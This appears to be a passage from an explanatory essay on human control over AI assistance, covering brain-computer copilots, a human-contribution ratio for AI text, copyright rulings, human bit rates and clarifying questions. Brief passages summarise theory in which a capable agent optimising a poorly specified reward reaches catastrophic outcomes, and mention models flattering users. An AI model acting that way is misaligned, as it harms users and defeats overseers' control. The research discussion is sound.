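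Ueda and colleagues varied the amount of help in smaller steps. Participants used a joystick to keep a cursor at the centre of a moving bar. At 33% automation, the computer removed a third of the distance between the cursor and the centre, and at full automation the cursor stayed at the centre whatever the person did. Two groups of 30 people rated their control and performance on seven-point scales.

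| Automation | Felt control compared with unaided steering | Felt performance compared with unaided steering |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | Higher | Higher |
| 66% | No significant difference | Higher |
| 80%, 85% and 90% | No significant difference | Higher |
| 95% | Lower | Higher |
| 100% | Lower | Higher |

At 90% automation, a joystick movement that would take the cursor 100 pixels from the centre without automation takes it only 10. The user has a tenth as many cursor positions to choose from, a loss of about 3.3 bits on a screen with fixed pixels. Yet participants' average rating of control was not significantly lower than when they steered alone. This may partly be because they were all trying to follow the centre. Someone who wanted to go elsewhere would presumably have noticed the loss much sooner.

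People seem to judge their own control both by whether the result matches what they expected their action to do and by whether things are going well. Ueda and colleagues suggest that the weight people give each kind of evidence depends on how reliable it is. A long delay makes it hard to connect a key press with a turn of the dot, so people rely more on success. With a little automation, people can mistake the correction for their own good steering, but when the cursor follows the target almost perfectly despite their clumsy movements, the mismatch becomes obvious. This would also explain the loss of binding with a strongly assisted mouse, since people know how a mouse normally responds.

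Success can affect felt control even when a person's actions barely differ. In Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe (2018), *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency*, people steered a dot to a target that changed unpredictably between white and blue, and the colour on arrival decided whether the trial counted as a success. People reported more control after successes, although they could not have timed their arrival to suit the colour. Limerick and colleagues describe a joystick experiment in which automation weakened binding when people missed the target, but not in the same way when they hit it. So the findings don't differ only because some researchers used ratings and others used binding.

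Users of brain–computer interfaces are especially prone to feeling control they don't have, because they can't feel a hand moving. In Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015), *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, 15 people imagined clasping their left or right hand to move a cursor. In some trials, the computer moved the cursor at random. Participants still said they felt in control in 39% of these trials on average, though this varied widely between individuals. They were more likely to say so when the cursor happened to spend more time moving in the requested direction. In a separate analysis of eight participants, after accounting for the cursor's movement, the decoder's accuracy explained almost none of the remaining variation in felt control.

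Felt control is thus poor evidence that a copilot is following its user. Intentional binding doesn't simply measure influence over the outcome, either. In Coyle and colleagues' other experiment, binding was stronger when people tapped their own arm than when they pressed a key, although both actions produced the same beep. The feeling of control still matters, however. In *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022) argue that people are less willing to accept systems that make them feel powerless, and may disengage from the task. They add that an illusion of control could keep an operator attentive, but that creating one deliberately raises ethical questions.

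### Three levels of help in a kitchen

*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026) measured success, effort and felt control together. Thirty healthy adults worked in pairs, each with a robot in a simulated kitchen. Each person had to get one of two foods and one of two drinks. With assisted teleoperation, they steered the robot with their eyes, selected objects by looking at them, and chose actions by imagining movements. With shared autonomy, they only had to look at a destination and the robot drove there. With full automation, they chose a meal and a drink by imagining movements, and the robots did the rest.

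| | Assisted teleoperation | Shared autonomy | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful trials | 2 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Average completion time | 483 seconds | 425 seconds | 151 seconds |
| Average time spent on commands | 250 seconds | 143 seconds | 17 seconds |

People found full automation the easiest and generally preferred it for routine tasks, though some wanted to be able to intervene. Their sense of control differed less clearly. A questionnaire measure of positive agency varied across the three levels (p = 0.046), but no two levels differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. The largest gap, between shared autonomy and full automation, had a p-value of 0.065. Douglas and colleagues write in their abstract that shared autonomy "preserved user agency", but these results don't support so strong a conclusion. The participants didn't depend on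 carers for their meals, and people who do may value control differently.

The task contains only four bits of intention per pair, one for each choice between two foods or two drinks. With full automation, users provide little more than those four bits, while with teleoperation they must also drive the robot, which takes many commands but adds no information about what they want to eat or drink. Users had less success with teleoperation, although they provided more input.

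The source of the four bits is less clear. In offline tests, the EEG decoder was right only 59% of the time when choosing between two options, which conveys about 0.02 bits per choice. Four independent choices at this accuracy would all be right about 12% of the time, far below the 67% success rate under full automation. But users could also clench their jaw to cancel a wrong selection, and a separate decoder recognised clenches with 96% accuracy. The live system also waited for three matching EEG readings in a row, which may have improved accuracy. Even so, jaw clenches probably contributed much of the information that seems to come from brain activity. Douglas and colleagues also caution that shared autonomy used an eye tracker to select objects while full automation didn't, so the difference in their results isn't due to autonomy alone.

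### Same brain signals, different help

One way to avoid this confusion is to keep the user's signals the same and change only the assistance. *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Nagarajan, 2026) proposes comparing a decoder alone, a decoder with automatic completion, and a decoder whose completion takes uncertainty into account, all using the same decoded neural evidence. Any difference in the results must then come from the assistance. The paper is a perspective with no new data, but the two-target example illustrates what such a comparison could find.

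Take the decoder that is right 85% of the time, and the user who wants one target nine times in ten. A cautious copilot could accept a reading of "common" immediately but ask for a second reading after "rare". If both readings are "rare", they favour the rare target by about 32 to 1, which is enough to outweigh the user's habits. Otherwise, the copilot selects the common target. Assuming the two readings are independent, the three policies compare as follows:

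| Policy | Right when user wants common | Right when user wants rare | Overall accuracy | ITR (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder alone | 85% | 85% | 85% | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Always choose the likelier target | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0.53 | 0 |
| Ask again after "rare" | 98% | 72% | 95% | 0.72 | 0.22 |

The cautious copilot is the most accurate and conveys the most information about what the user wants, but it needs an extra reading in 22% of selections. The rare target is still harder to select with this copilot than with the decoder alone, so a user who cares a lot about rare requests might prefer less help.

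Under Nagarajan's framework, the system should assist quickly when the user's intention is clear and little is at stake. When the evidence is uncertain, it should be more guarded, for example by listing alternatives or asking for a quick confirmation. If a mistake could be serious, it should require explicit confirmation or return control to the user. Nagarajan doesn't specify the thresholds and expects them to differ between, say, a speech interface and a wheelchair.

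The proposal is mainly aimed at copilots that keep learning from their users. Nagarajan uses the term "neuroadaptive overfitting" for assistance that adapts to short-term signs of success, such as quick acceptance, while serving the user's lasting goals less well. Suppose the two-target copilot treats each selection that the user doesn't reverse as evidence of what they wanted. Some users will let a wrong selection stand because correcting it is tiring. The copilot's estimate of how often they want the rare target might then drop to 1%, and outweighing that estimate would take three readings of "rare" instead of two. Each time they left such an error uncorrected, the estimate would fall further, making the rare target harder to select.

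Researchers can most easily hold the neural evidence fixed when each selection is separate, because they can replay the same recordings through several copilots. With a moving cursor, the user responds to what they see. A different copilot would have moved the cursor differently and changed the user's brain activity, so a replay can't show how the user would have corrected it. Researchers would also need to switch between copilots at random while people use them. Nagarajan further recommends gradually reducing the assistance and checking how well people manage. This matters most in rehabilitation, where a patient who lets the machine do the work may not relearn the movement.

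## How much of an AI-written text came from the person?

When a chatbot turns a one-line request into a letter, the software writes nearly every word, and it is harder to tell how much of the result came from the user than when a copilot closes a robot's gripper on a block the user chose. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) proposes expressing the user's share as a percentage, based on a comparison of the text's surprisal with and without the user's prompt.

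A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. The surprisals of the tokens add up to the surprisal of the whole text. Xie and colleagues calculate this total twice, once with nothing in front of the text and once with the prompt in front of it:

human contribution = (surprisal without the prompt − surprisal given the prompt) / surprisal without the prompt

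Suppose a letter has a surprisal of 300 bits without the prompt and 240 bits given the prompt. The prompt accounts for 60 bits, so the human contribution is 60/300, or 20%. If the user had dictated the whole letter and the model had repeated it, almost no surprisal would remain given the prompt, and the ratio would be close to 100%. Xie and colleagues call this quantity mutual information, although it is calculated from one prompt and one text rather than averaged over many.

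The other 240 bits reflect how many different letters the model could have written in reply to the same prompt, not how much skill or knowledge it supplied. Engineers can change this number with a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. When Xie and colleagues raised it from 0.3 to 0.9, the measured human contribution generally fell, although the prompts hadn't changed. At a temperature of zero, a model always gives the same reply to the same prompt. If the calculation used the probabilities at that setting, no surprisal would remain given the prompt. The model would add no information, like Shannon's machine for computing π, and someone who typed "write a poem" would score 100% without choosing any of the poem's words.

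### From a full draft to a four-word subject

To test the ratio, Xie and colleagues collected 2,000 texts of each of four kinds: research paper abstracts, news articles, patent abstracts and poems. They asked six language models either to polish the full text or to write a new one from a summary, a title or, except for poems, a subject of a few words. For news articles, the full text was about 530 words, the summary 78, the title 9 and the subject 4. The models included Llama-3 and Mixtral, whose probabilities are public, and GPT-4o, whose probabilities the researchers treated as unavailable.

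When Llama-3 and Mixtral scored their own texts, the ratio tended to fall in all four domains with each cut in the input. It also fell when the researchers asked for longer texts from the same titles, because the same input then made up a smaller share of the output. A score of 20% represents more bits in a long article than in a short abstract, so it would help to report the bits alongside the percentage. Instructions to write formally, informally, vividly or objectively made little difference to the ratio.

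Llama-3 and Mixtral could also substitute for models whose probabilities weren't available. The order of the scores stayed the same, with polishing highest and writing from a subject lowest. But surprisal depends on the model that predicts the text, so percentages are only comparable if the same model is used to calculate them.

The researchers then checked the ratio against human judgment. Three annotators judged which example in each of 1,500 pairs had the higher human contribution. One pair consisted of a poem about a mother at her dying son's bedside and a patent abstract for a woven stent, both written from summaries. The majority's choice matched the ratio's ranking in 95.93% of pairs.

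Two features of the test make that figure less impressive. Xie and colleagues excluded close calls by using only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, and most of the disagreements came from pairs that differed by less than 0.2. They also told the annotators to judge human contribution as the information in the human input relative to the total information in the output, which is how the ratio is defined. The test therefore shows that the formula matches people's estimates of that quantity, but not that people would have defined human contribution that way themselves.

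Xie and colleagues also used Llama-3 to score 2,500 real ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection. Requests to edit or rewrite something generally scored higher than requests for creative writing. In their two examples, an editing request scored 92.86% and a creative one scored 16.14%. Nobody knows the true percentages, so these examples can only show that the order is plausible.

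A high score for editing can also mislead if the user didn't write the text they pasted in. GPT-3.5 wrote all the summaries in the main experiment, but the formula still counted them as human input because it counts whatever is in the prompt, regardless of who wrote it. If a student asked one chatbot for an essay and pasted it into another to polish the prose, the result would score about as high as if the student had written the draft. Anyone who uses the ratio to establish authorship therefore needs proof of where the input came from, and Xie and colleagues suggest certifying it with documentation.

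### Scoring a text without its prompt

The prompt is often missing, or the text came from a long exchange of messages rather than a single prompt. Any text could also have come from a prompt that contained it in full. Xie and colleagues therefore estimate the least that the person must have contributed.

They assume that the unknown prompt made the text roughly as predictable as a model's replies usually are. To set a limit, they had each model reply five times to 2,500 WildChat prompts, measured the average surprisal per token given the prompt, and added one standard deviation. With this ceiling, the formula becomes

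minimum contribution = (surprisal without the prompt − number of tokens × ceiling) / surprisal without the prompt

If the ceiling is 0.8 bits per token, the 300-token letter could have had a surprisal of up to 240 bits given its prompt, and the minimum contribution is again 20%. A blander letter of the same length might have a surprisal of only 210 bits without any prompt, so the formula would give (210 − 240)/210, or about −14%. A person can't contribute a negative share. The result is negative because the 240-bit ceiling is higher than the letter's surprisal without a prompt, and Xie and colleagues interpret it to mean that a model could plausibly have written the letter with little or no human input.

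This version agreed with the annotators on 92.87% of the same pairs. It also separated human from AI-generated text on four public benchmarks, scoring between 0.96 and 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Dividing the formula through by the number of tokens makes it clearer what the estimate depends on:

minimum contribution = 1 − ceiling / average surprisal per token

For a given model, the estimate ranks texts only by how unpredictable they are. Someone who writes a conventional thank-you note unaided could get a negative score, which isn't strictly a mistake because the estimate is only a minimum and a model could have written the same note. But someone who types a short request asking a model for a list of random words could get a very high score. If the words average 8 bits per token, the estimate is 90%. The ceiling is a typical value plus a margin, not a true maximum, so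 the "minimum" can exceed what the person contributed when a reply is unusual.

### Does a higher ratio mean more control?

Xie and colleagues tried to inflate the original ratio by adding either "Always choose words you rarely use" or "Mimic human writing" to the prompts. Neither instruction had much effect, but neither gave any information about the content, and a user who wanted a higher score could supply more content.

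Suppose the user who scored 20% pastes in a paragraph of trivia and tells the model to repeat it at the end of the letter. The paragraph might add 200 bits to the letter's surprisal without the prompt, but only 5 bits given the prompt. The totals become 500 and 245 bits, and the ratio rises to 51%. The extra information did come from the user, but they have no more control over the original letter, which is the part they care about.

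The ratio can also understate a person's contribution when the instruction is short. Suppose a manager's AI assistant has read a job offer and is equally likely to draft an acceptance or a refusal. The manager types "decline". This decides the most important thing about the letter but removes only 1 bit of surprisal, so in a 300-bit letter the ratio is 0.3%. If the manager asks for a letter twice as long, the ratio roughly halves, even though the instruction still determines whether the letter accepts or refuses the offer.

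The basic formula also leaves out what people do after the model replies. Suppose the user generates 16 drafts from the same prompt and sends the best one. The formula uses only the prompt and the chosen draft, so it gives the same 20% as if this draft had been the only one. Choosing among 16 drafts conveys at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits, and only if the user was equally likely to choose any of them. The same limit follows from the letter's surprisal, because generating 16 drafts makes any particular letter at most 16 times as likely to be sent. This lowers its surprisal by at most 4 bits, from 240 to 236. Counting the choice would raise the ratio from 20% to at most 21.3%.

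Those 4 bits can matter a great deal to the user. If each draft independently has a 10% chance of being acceptable, the chance that at least one of 16 drafts is acceptable is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. Choosing among 16 drafts hardly changes the ratio, but it makes the user about eight times as likely to get a letter they would want to send. A user who builds the letter from ten paragraphs, choosing each from 16 versions, can convey up to 40 bits by selection alone.

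Rejected drafts are harder to score, because if the user throws a letter away there may be no final text. Someone who reads a draft carefully and sends it unchanged gets the same ratio as someone who sends it unread. We could tell them apart only by seeing what each does with a bad draft.

When a person edits a model's output, the prompt no longer accounts for everything they contributed. Deleting the word "not" can reverse a letter's meaning while leaving almost all of its tokens in place. Xie and colleagues applied their prompt-free estimate to 1,000 news articles that a model revised over several rounds. Asking the model to add detail generally lowered the estimate, and correcting grammar barely changed it. Correcting invented facts often raised it, which makes sense if the corrections restored information the user had supplied. But this version of the estimate uses only the text at each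 round, so it can't show whether the person or the model noticed the mistake.

Xie and colleagues acknowledge that selection and editing may be important creative work, particularly in copyright cases, and they warn against equating informational contribution with creativity or originality. Their ratio is a reasonable measure of how much of a text's information came from the prompt, but as a measure of control it weights detail too heavily relative to decisions.

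### Control without bits in copyright law

American copyright protection also depends on a person's contribution to a work, but not on a calculated percentage. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) concludes that copyright doesn't cover material "where there is insufficient human control over the expressive elements." It found that prompts alone didn't provide enough control with the AI systems generally available at the time.

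The reasoning is that copyright protects the expression of an idea but not the idea itself, so it covers a particular picture of a cat but not the idea of painting one. Giving an artist detailed suggestions doesn't make someone an author of the painting, and the Office treats most prompts as similar instructions. To illustrate, it asked Google's Gemini for a bespectacled cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper, with many details of lighting and style. The image included the glasses and the pipe but not the "highly detailed wood" in the prompt. The prompt hadn't specified the cat's breed or pose, or the human hand that held the newspaper in the image. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different picture.

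Under Xie and colleagues' formula, the image still had high surprisal given the prompt. But the Office doesn't regard unpredictability as decisive. Jackson Pollock couldn't predict exactly where his paint would land, but he chose the colours and number of layers and made the movements himself. The Office considers this enough for authorship because he was mainly responsible for carrying out his idea.

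Commenters on the Office's plans disagreed about whether repeated prompting makes someone the author of the output. A publishers' association compared a person who keeps prompting until the output looks right to a painter who keeps dabbing at a canvas. The law professor Daniel Gervais replied, in effect, that a customer who searches a gallery for a painting of an elephant at sunset doesn't become the author of the one they find. The Office sided with Gervais, comparing repeated prompting to re-rolling dice and adding that effort isn't a basis for copyright.

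The bit count gives some support to this view. Choosing one image from 600 conveys at most log₂ 600, or 9.2 bits, however many hours it takes. It also reveals a weakness in the comparison with dice, because someone who rewrites a prompt after each result can add information with every revision. The ratio and the Office's approach agree in some cases and diverge in others:

| What the person does | Human contribution ratio | U.S. Copyright Office |
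|---|---|---|
| Has AI polish their own draft | High | Protects their expression where it remains perceptible |
| Adds facts and ideas to a prompt | Usually rises if the output uses them | Facts and ideas are not protected |
| Picks one output from many | Leaves out the choice | Not authorship in itself |
| Arranges AI images alongside their own text | Leaves out the arrangement | Can protect a creative arrangement |
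| Edits the output | Leaves out the edits | Can protect sufficiently original edits |

Under the Office's approach, a small but creative change can count even if it hardly affects the ratio, but the approach depends more on judgment. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) noted in March that neither the Office nor the courts had set a clear threshold for how much human contribution is enough. Other countries have taken different positions. The U.S. Copyright Office reports that in 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled that a man owned the copyright in an image he had made with the Stable Diffusion image generator, because his selection of more than 150 prompts and his later adjustments reflected his own intellectual work.

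American courts have settled only the case in which the applicant claims no human creative contribution. IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court ruled against one such applicant, Stephen Thaler, in March 2025, holding that a machine can't be an author. The court expressly left open how much direction a person must give an AI tool to count as the author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

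The artist Jason Allen has brought a more difficult case. He used more than 600 prompts to produce an image with Midjourney, another image generator, then revised it in Photoshop. He argues that the Office is holding AI users to a stricter standard than photographers, who get copyright even when chance affects their pictures. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), government lawyers reply that Allen supplied ideas and picked a favourite from the results, but didn't control the visual elements that Midjourney generated. They add that he could probably have registered the image if he had agreed to exclude the AI-generated material from his claim. Registration would then have protected his own edits. Both sides had submitted their arguments by May 2026. At that time, IP & Media Law Updates expected the decision to be the first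 to directly address how much human direction is enough for copyright.

That month, Ankit Sahni sued over an AI-generated image. He had given the program his own photograph of a sunset and told it to apply the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. Xie and colleagues' ratio covers only text, but a version for images would probably give Sahni a large share, since his photograph determined much of the composition. The Office refused registration because it concluded that the program, not Sahni, had generated the picture's expressive elements.

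## Can a short instruction steer a capable assistant?

The manager who typed "decline" settled the most important question about a letter with one bit, although that bit barely raised the human contribution ratio. A few words can now start hours of work by an AI assistant, such as writing and testing a program. People can't say much in a few seconds, so whether they get the work they wanted depends on how much they needed to say.

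### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people perceive, choose and act at roughly 10 bits per second, whatever they are doing. An expert typist writes 120 words per minute, or ten characters per second, at about one bit per character. That might only reflect slow fingers, so the two neuroscientists also looked at tasks that separate perception from movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then puts on a blindfold and solves it. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and one record-setter studied his for about 5.5 seconds, which makes 11.8 bits per second. These are some of the other rates they collected:

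| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The highest figure is ten times the lowest, so 10 bits per second is only a rough, order-of-magnitude estimate. Part of the spread probably comes from different assumptions about how predictable language is, which may be why one estimate for spoken language is three times the other.

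Zheng and Meister count only differences that change the task's result. Hitting a key harder produces the same letter, so they treat the force as noise. The dancer whose repeatable movements came to more than 600 bits per second is therefore not a counterexample. Zheng and Meister leave dancing out because its information rate is hard to define.

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that all the estimates come from people using their natural bodies, so we don't yet know whether the brain has a faster internal stream of plans that a better interface could reach. Zheng and Meister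 doubt it, and predict that someone with a brain implant would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second and could do as well with a telephone.

Instructing an assistant is a conscious task, so the low figure seems right here. Suppose someone types a 60-character request in six seconds, which is about 60 bits, and the assistant replies with a 3,000-token report. If each token has a surprisal of 0.8 bits given the request, the report contains another 2,400 bits, forty times what the user supplied. Reading it would take nearly ten minutes at 238 words per minute, the rate for non-fiction given in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026).

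### Four hundred gigabits

Some people have tried to use these rates to calculate a limit on humanity's control over the world. Each bit of choice can at best halve the possibilities that remain. At 50 bits per second, the top of Zheng and Meister's range, eight billion people could together make at most 400 gigabits of choices per second. This estimate is generous because the 50-bit rate comes from recognising objects and the calculation assumes that no two people's choices overlap. At 10 bits per second, the total is 80 gigabits per second.

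*Planetary Scale Information Transmission in the Biosphere and Technosphere* gives a similar number for a different quantity, the information people convey to each other. It assumes that eight billion people communicate for a tenth of the time, at 39 bits per second, with about ten others. The result is around 320 gigabits per second, but that counts the same words once for each listener, and the speakers produce only about 31 gigabits per second.

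None of these numbers is obviously small. Someone who makes one binary choice per second for a year selects one of many possible sequences, and the number of those sequences has about 9.5 million digits. A bit count also doesn't measure how much a choice matters, since one bit can specify a choice between two fonts or between war and peace.

A stronger objection is that a person can start something that goes on acting for them. A user might press a button to switch on an assistant that reliably works out what they want and does it. The press conveys at most one bit, but the world might then change in thousands of ways that suit the user. The assistant could learn the user's wishes by reading old letters, watching the user or asking questions. The 400 gigabits therefore limit how fast people can express new choices, not how closely events can match what they want.

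A post on the forum LessWrong, *information throughput of biological humans and frontier*, put the output of all frontier language models together at about 10 million tokens, or 100 megabits, per second. That is far below its limit of about 500 gigabits per second for humanity, although use of the models has almost certainly grown since. The post also counts about 10 bits per token, much more than a token usually contains once the prompt is known. It cautions that both figures are upper bounds and that there is little reason to compare them. The imbalance that matters for control is between a single request and the work that follows from it.

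### How short is too short?

Several theorists have tried to prove that a short message can leave an AI system unable to do what people want. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) models the human feedback used to train language models as a two-stage channel. People first form a judgment from their values, then express it as feedback, such as a preference between two answers. By the data-processing inequality, the feedback can't contain more information about their values than the stage with the lower capacity can carry.

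Cao then applies Fano's inequality, which limits how often anyone can identify the right possibility from too little information. Suppose there are M equally likely targets, each of which calls for a different action. If C is the number of bits that get through, then

average loss ≥ (ε + Δ) × (1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M)

Here ε is the largest possible loss for the right action, and the loss for a wrong action is at least Δ higher. With 1,024 targets, a loss of 0 for the right action and 1 for a wrong one, and 4 bits of feedback, the system must fail at least 1 − 5/10, or half, of the time. A plain four-bit instruction does much worse, because its 16 possible messages can lead to at most 16 different actions, so the system would be right at most 16 times in 1,024.

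Cao concludes that adding more labels can't get below this floor if the capacity and the complexity of people's values stay the same. That conclusion depends on each label concerning a newly drawn target, as it does in the model. If a person could instead give three independent pieces of feedback about the same target, each worth 4 bits, up to 12 bits would get through and the floor would disappear. Cao's capacities also assume a given distribution of values, unlike Shannon's. Cao notes that the theory is consistent with reports of models flattering their users, but so are other explanations.

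Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer must convey to make a very capable agent safe. The designer has a true reward function, which scores every possible outcome, and sends a message of k bits about it. The agent builds an approximate reward function from the message and maximises that instead. The message must satisfy

k ≥ I(true reward; approximate reward)

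A set of 100,000 choices between pairs of answers can convey at most 100,000 bits about what the designer values, if the pairs themselves contain no hints. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, avoiding catastrophe would take an impractically large number of bits. In those conditions, nearly all the outcomes a powerful agent could bring about are much worse than leaving things alone, so an agent that optimises a poorly informed objective tends to reach one of them. Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If the agent does nothing, the grid still works, and random changes would rarely do harm. The danger comes from an agent competent enough to find extreme ways of raising its score.

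The theorem assumes that the objective rewards only outcomes and never changes, and that the agent knows its environment well enough to find the best policy for that objective. It doesn't cover someone who can stop the agent and revise the objective after seeing what it does. Marklund and colleagues also show that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces useful results.

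Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026) prove in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* that some error is unavoidable whenever people's tasks differ in more ways than the prompt can express. In their example, a patient rates pain on a ten-point scale, and a language model recommends a treatment. All pain levels within a tenth of the range get the same rating, so the model can do no better than aim for the middle of that tenth. It will typically be wrong by about 3% of the range, however much data it trained on.

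But an error of 3% might not matter. If the right treatment varies between patients with a standard deviation of 10% of the range, the rounding adds only about 0.06 bits of surprisal on average to the model's predictions. The patient can also say "6.4", which makes the interval ten times narrower and the extra surprisal a hundred times smaller. The theorem proves that the error is above zero when the message has limited capacity, but not that it is large.

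Mguni and colleagues derive another floor that adding detail to the prompt can't remove. If a safety rule stops the model from giving more than a 60% probability that a case is urgent, the model can't report 90% when that is the correct figure, even if it understands the request perfectly.

All these results are theorems about idealised models, not measurements of how often real assistants fail. They also depend on how finely people need to distinguish outcomes.

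### Near enough

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Cherep and colleagues (2026) recall a Jorge Luis Borges story in which mapmakers draw a map as large as their empire. A prompt that settled every detail of a picture would be similarly useless, because it might have to be as long as the picture's data. People don't need such prompts, since most of the details don't matter to them.

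Suppose an assistant could write 1,024 different letters, all equally likely until the user says something. If only one of them will do, the user needs log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits to pick it out. If 64 of them are acceptable, the user needs only

log₂(1,024/64) = log₂ 16 = 4 bits

The letters might fall into 16 groups of 64 by message and tone. The user would name a group, and the assistant would pick any letter in it. The other 6 bits still appear in the letter, but the user doesn't care how they turn out. Cao's floor also disappears, because there are now only 16 targets to tell apart. log₂ M is therefore 4, and 4 bits of feedback are enough.

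Four bits suffice only if the user and the assistant divide up the letters in the same way. If the user can't name a pattern that the acceptable letters follow, the user could go through the letters in random order and give the number of the first acceptable one. Giving that number takes about 5.4 bits on average, but the user has to read around 16 letters to find it.

Words usually provide the shared pattern. Xie and Alanwar compare a word to an index into a codebook that speaker and listener both hold. "Car" takes only a few bytes because the listener already knows what cars look like, whereas a photograph of a car takes a few hundred thousand. In Zheng and Meister's example, a paralysed person tells a robot "Siri: sip beer", and the two-word command is enough if the robot can predict the rest.

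### Whose defaults?

Codebooks differ from person to person. Xie and Alanwar cite a study of 100 people that found between 5 and 13 distinguishable meanings of common nouns such as "penguin". Each person assumed that others shared their meaning. An assistant fills the gaps in a request with whatever its training and settings make likely, which may suit most users but be wrong for a particular one.

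Suppose the assistant takes "a short, polite refusal" to mean one of the 16 groups of letters. For a typical user, 60 of the 64 letters in that group are acceptable, so a letter picked at random is right 94% of the time. Another user wants to refuse but leave open the possibility of accepting next year, and only 4 of the 64 letters do that. For this user, the same 4-bit instruction succeeds 6% of the time, no better than picking at random from all 1,024 letters when 64 are acceptable. To be sure of a suitable letter, this user must supply log₂(64/4) = 4 more bits, for a total of 8, twice as many as the typical user.

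*Intent Signal Theory* (Peng, 2026) divides a request into public parts, which a model can fill in from its training, and private parts, which only the user can supply. For example, if a user wants a competitive analysis about business clients but doesn't say so, the model may write a polished one about consumers. Peng proves that no model can recover a private detail if the prompt leaves it out and the model has no other source. The proof assumes a single exchange without memory or document search, and a user who already knows exactly what they want. It also assumes that the model has almost no information about the missing detail, so the result mostly restates the data-processing inequality.

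Peng's companion study removed one part of a request at a time, across several models and languages, and produced 2,880 outputs. In 31.5% of the combinations tested, the model could fill the gap well enough for the missing part to count as public, and the rest counted as private. Travel planning had the highest public share. Among the English outputs, 58.6% got the top score for meeting the user's goal but scored below 0.8 out of 1 for reproducing the specific details the user wanted, compared with 25.7% of the Chinese outputs.

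A language model had given those top scores of 5. When people rated 60 such outputs, their average score was 3.12. The percentages depend on how Peng divides up a request, and other researchers have not yet replicated them. Still, they suggest that a poor fit can be hard to notice in a well-made output, especially for an automated grader.

### Spending bits on the right question

An assistant can reduce this problem by asking before it acts. Four good yes-or-no questions would supply the 4 bits missing from the unusual refusal. But a question with a one-bit answer can be valuable or nearly worthless, so M R and colleagues score questions by how much the answer should improve the result:

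value of a question = expected value of the best result after the answer − expected value of the best result now

Suppose the manager's assistant doesn't know whether to accept or refuse the job offer, and a letter is worth 1 with the right decision and nothing with the wrong one. Guessing at even odds gives an expected value of 0.5, while asking raises it to 1, so the question is worth 0.5. The choice between opening with "Dear" or "Hello" might also be an even guess, but if the wrong greeting lowers the letter's value by only 0.02, asking about it is worth 0.01. Each answer contains one bit, but the question about the job is worth fifty times as much as the one about the greeting.

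M R and colleagues trained a small language model to choose its questions in this way. They took detailed descriptions of images, removed some of the details and turned the rest into ordinary requests. The model questioned a simulated user who knew the full description, then earned a reward based on the share of missing details it recovered. In a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions, participants matched reference images significantly better with the trained model than with the untrained one. They also answered fewer questions and took less time. This is good evidence that better questions can save users effort, but each participant had a reference image to aim for, and people at home often have a less definite goal.

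Tests with software agents also suggest that which questions an agent asks, and when, matter more than how many it asks. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained to ask relevant questions that users could answer matched GPT-5's success on programming tasks while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. The users in that experiment were simulated. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a method that asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in 84% of all cases. Other methods asked at about the same rate but were considerably worse at telling vague instructions from clear ones.

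*LHAW* (2026) removed information from longer tasks and let the agents ask for it. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming problems, asking questions raised GPT-5.2's success rate by 22 percentage points to 91%, where a problem counted as solved if any of three attempts worked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 79% and gained nothing from being able to ask. GPT-5.2 asked the most questions but gained the least per question on two other sets of tasks. On simulated office work, Gemini 3 Pro asked in only 18% of trials and gained the most per question. A user who can send only a few bits per second would probably prefer an agent that asks selectively, though someone with plenty of time might prefer one that asks more.

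What is missing from an instruction also matters. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that answers to agents' questions would raise success by about 15 percentage points when the goal is unclear, 8 when background information is unclear or missing, and only 3 when the problem is a constraint, such as a rule about what the agent must not change. Even with those answers, agents would do 34 points worse when an instruction left a constraint out than when it stated one ambiguously. One likely reason is that an ambiguous constraint gives the agent something to ask about, while an agent may not think to ask about a constraint it has no reason to suspect.

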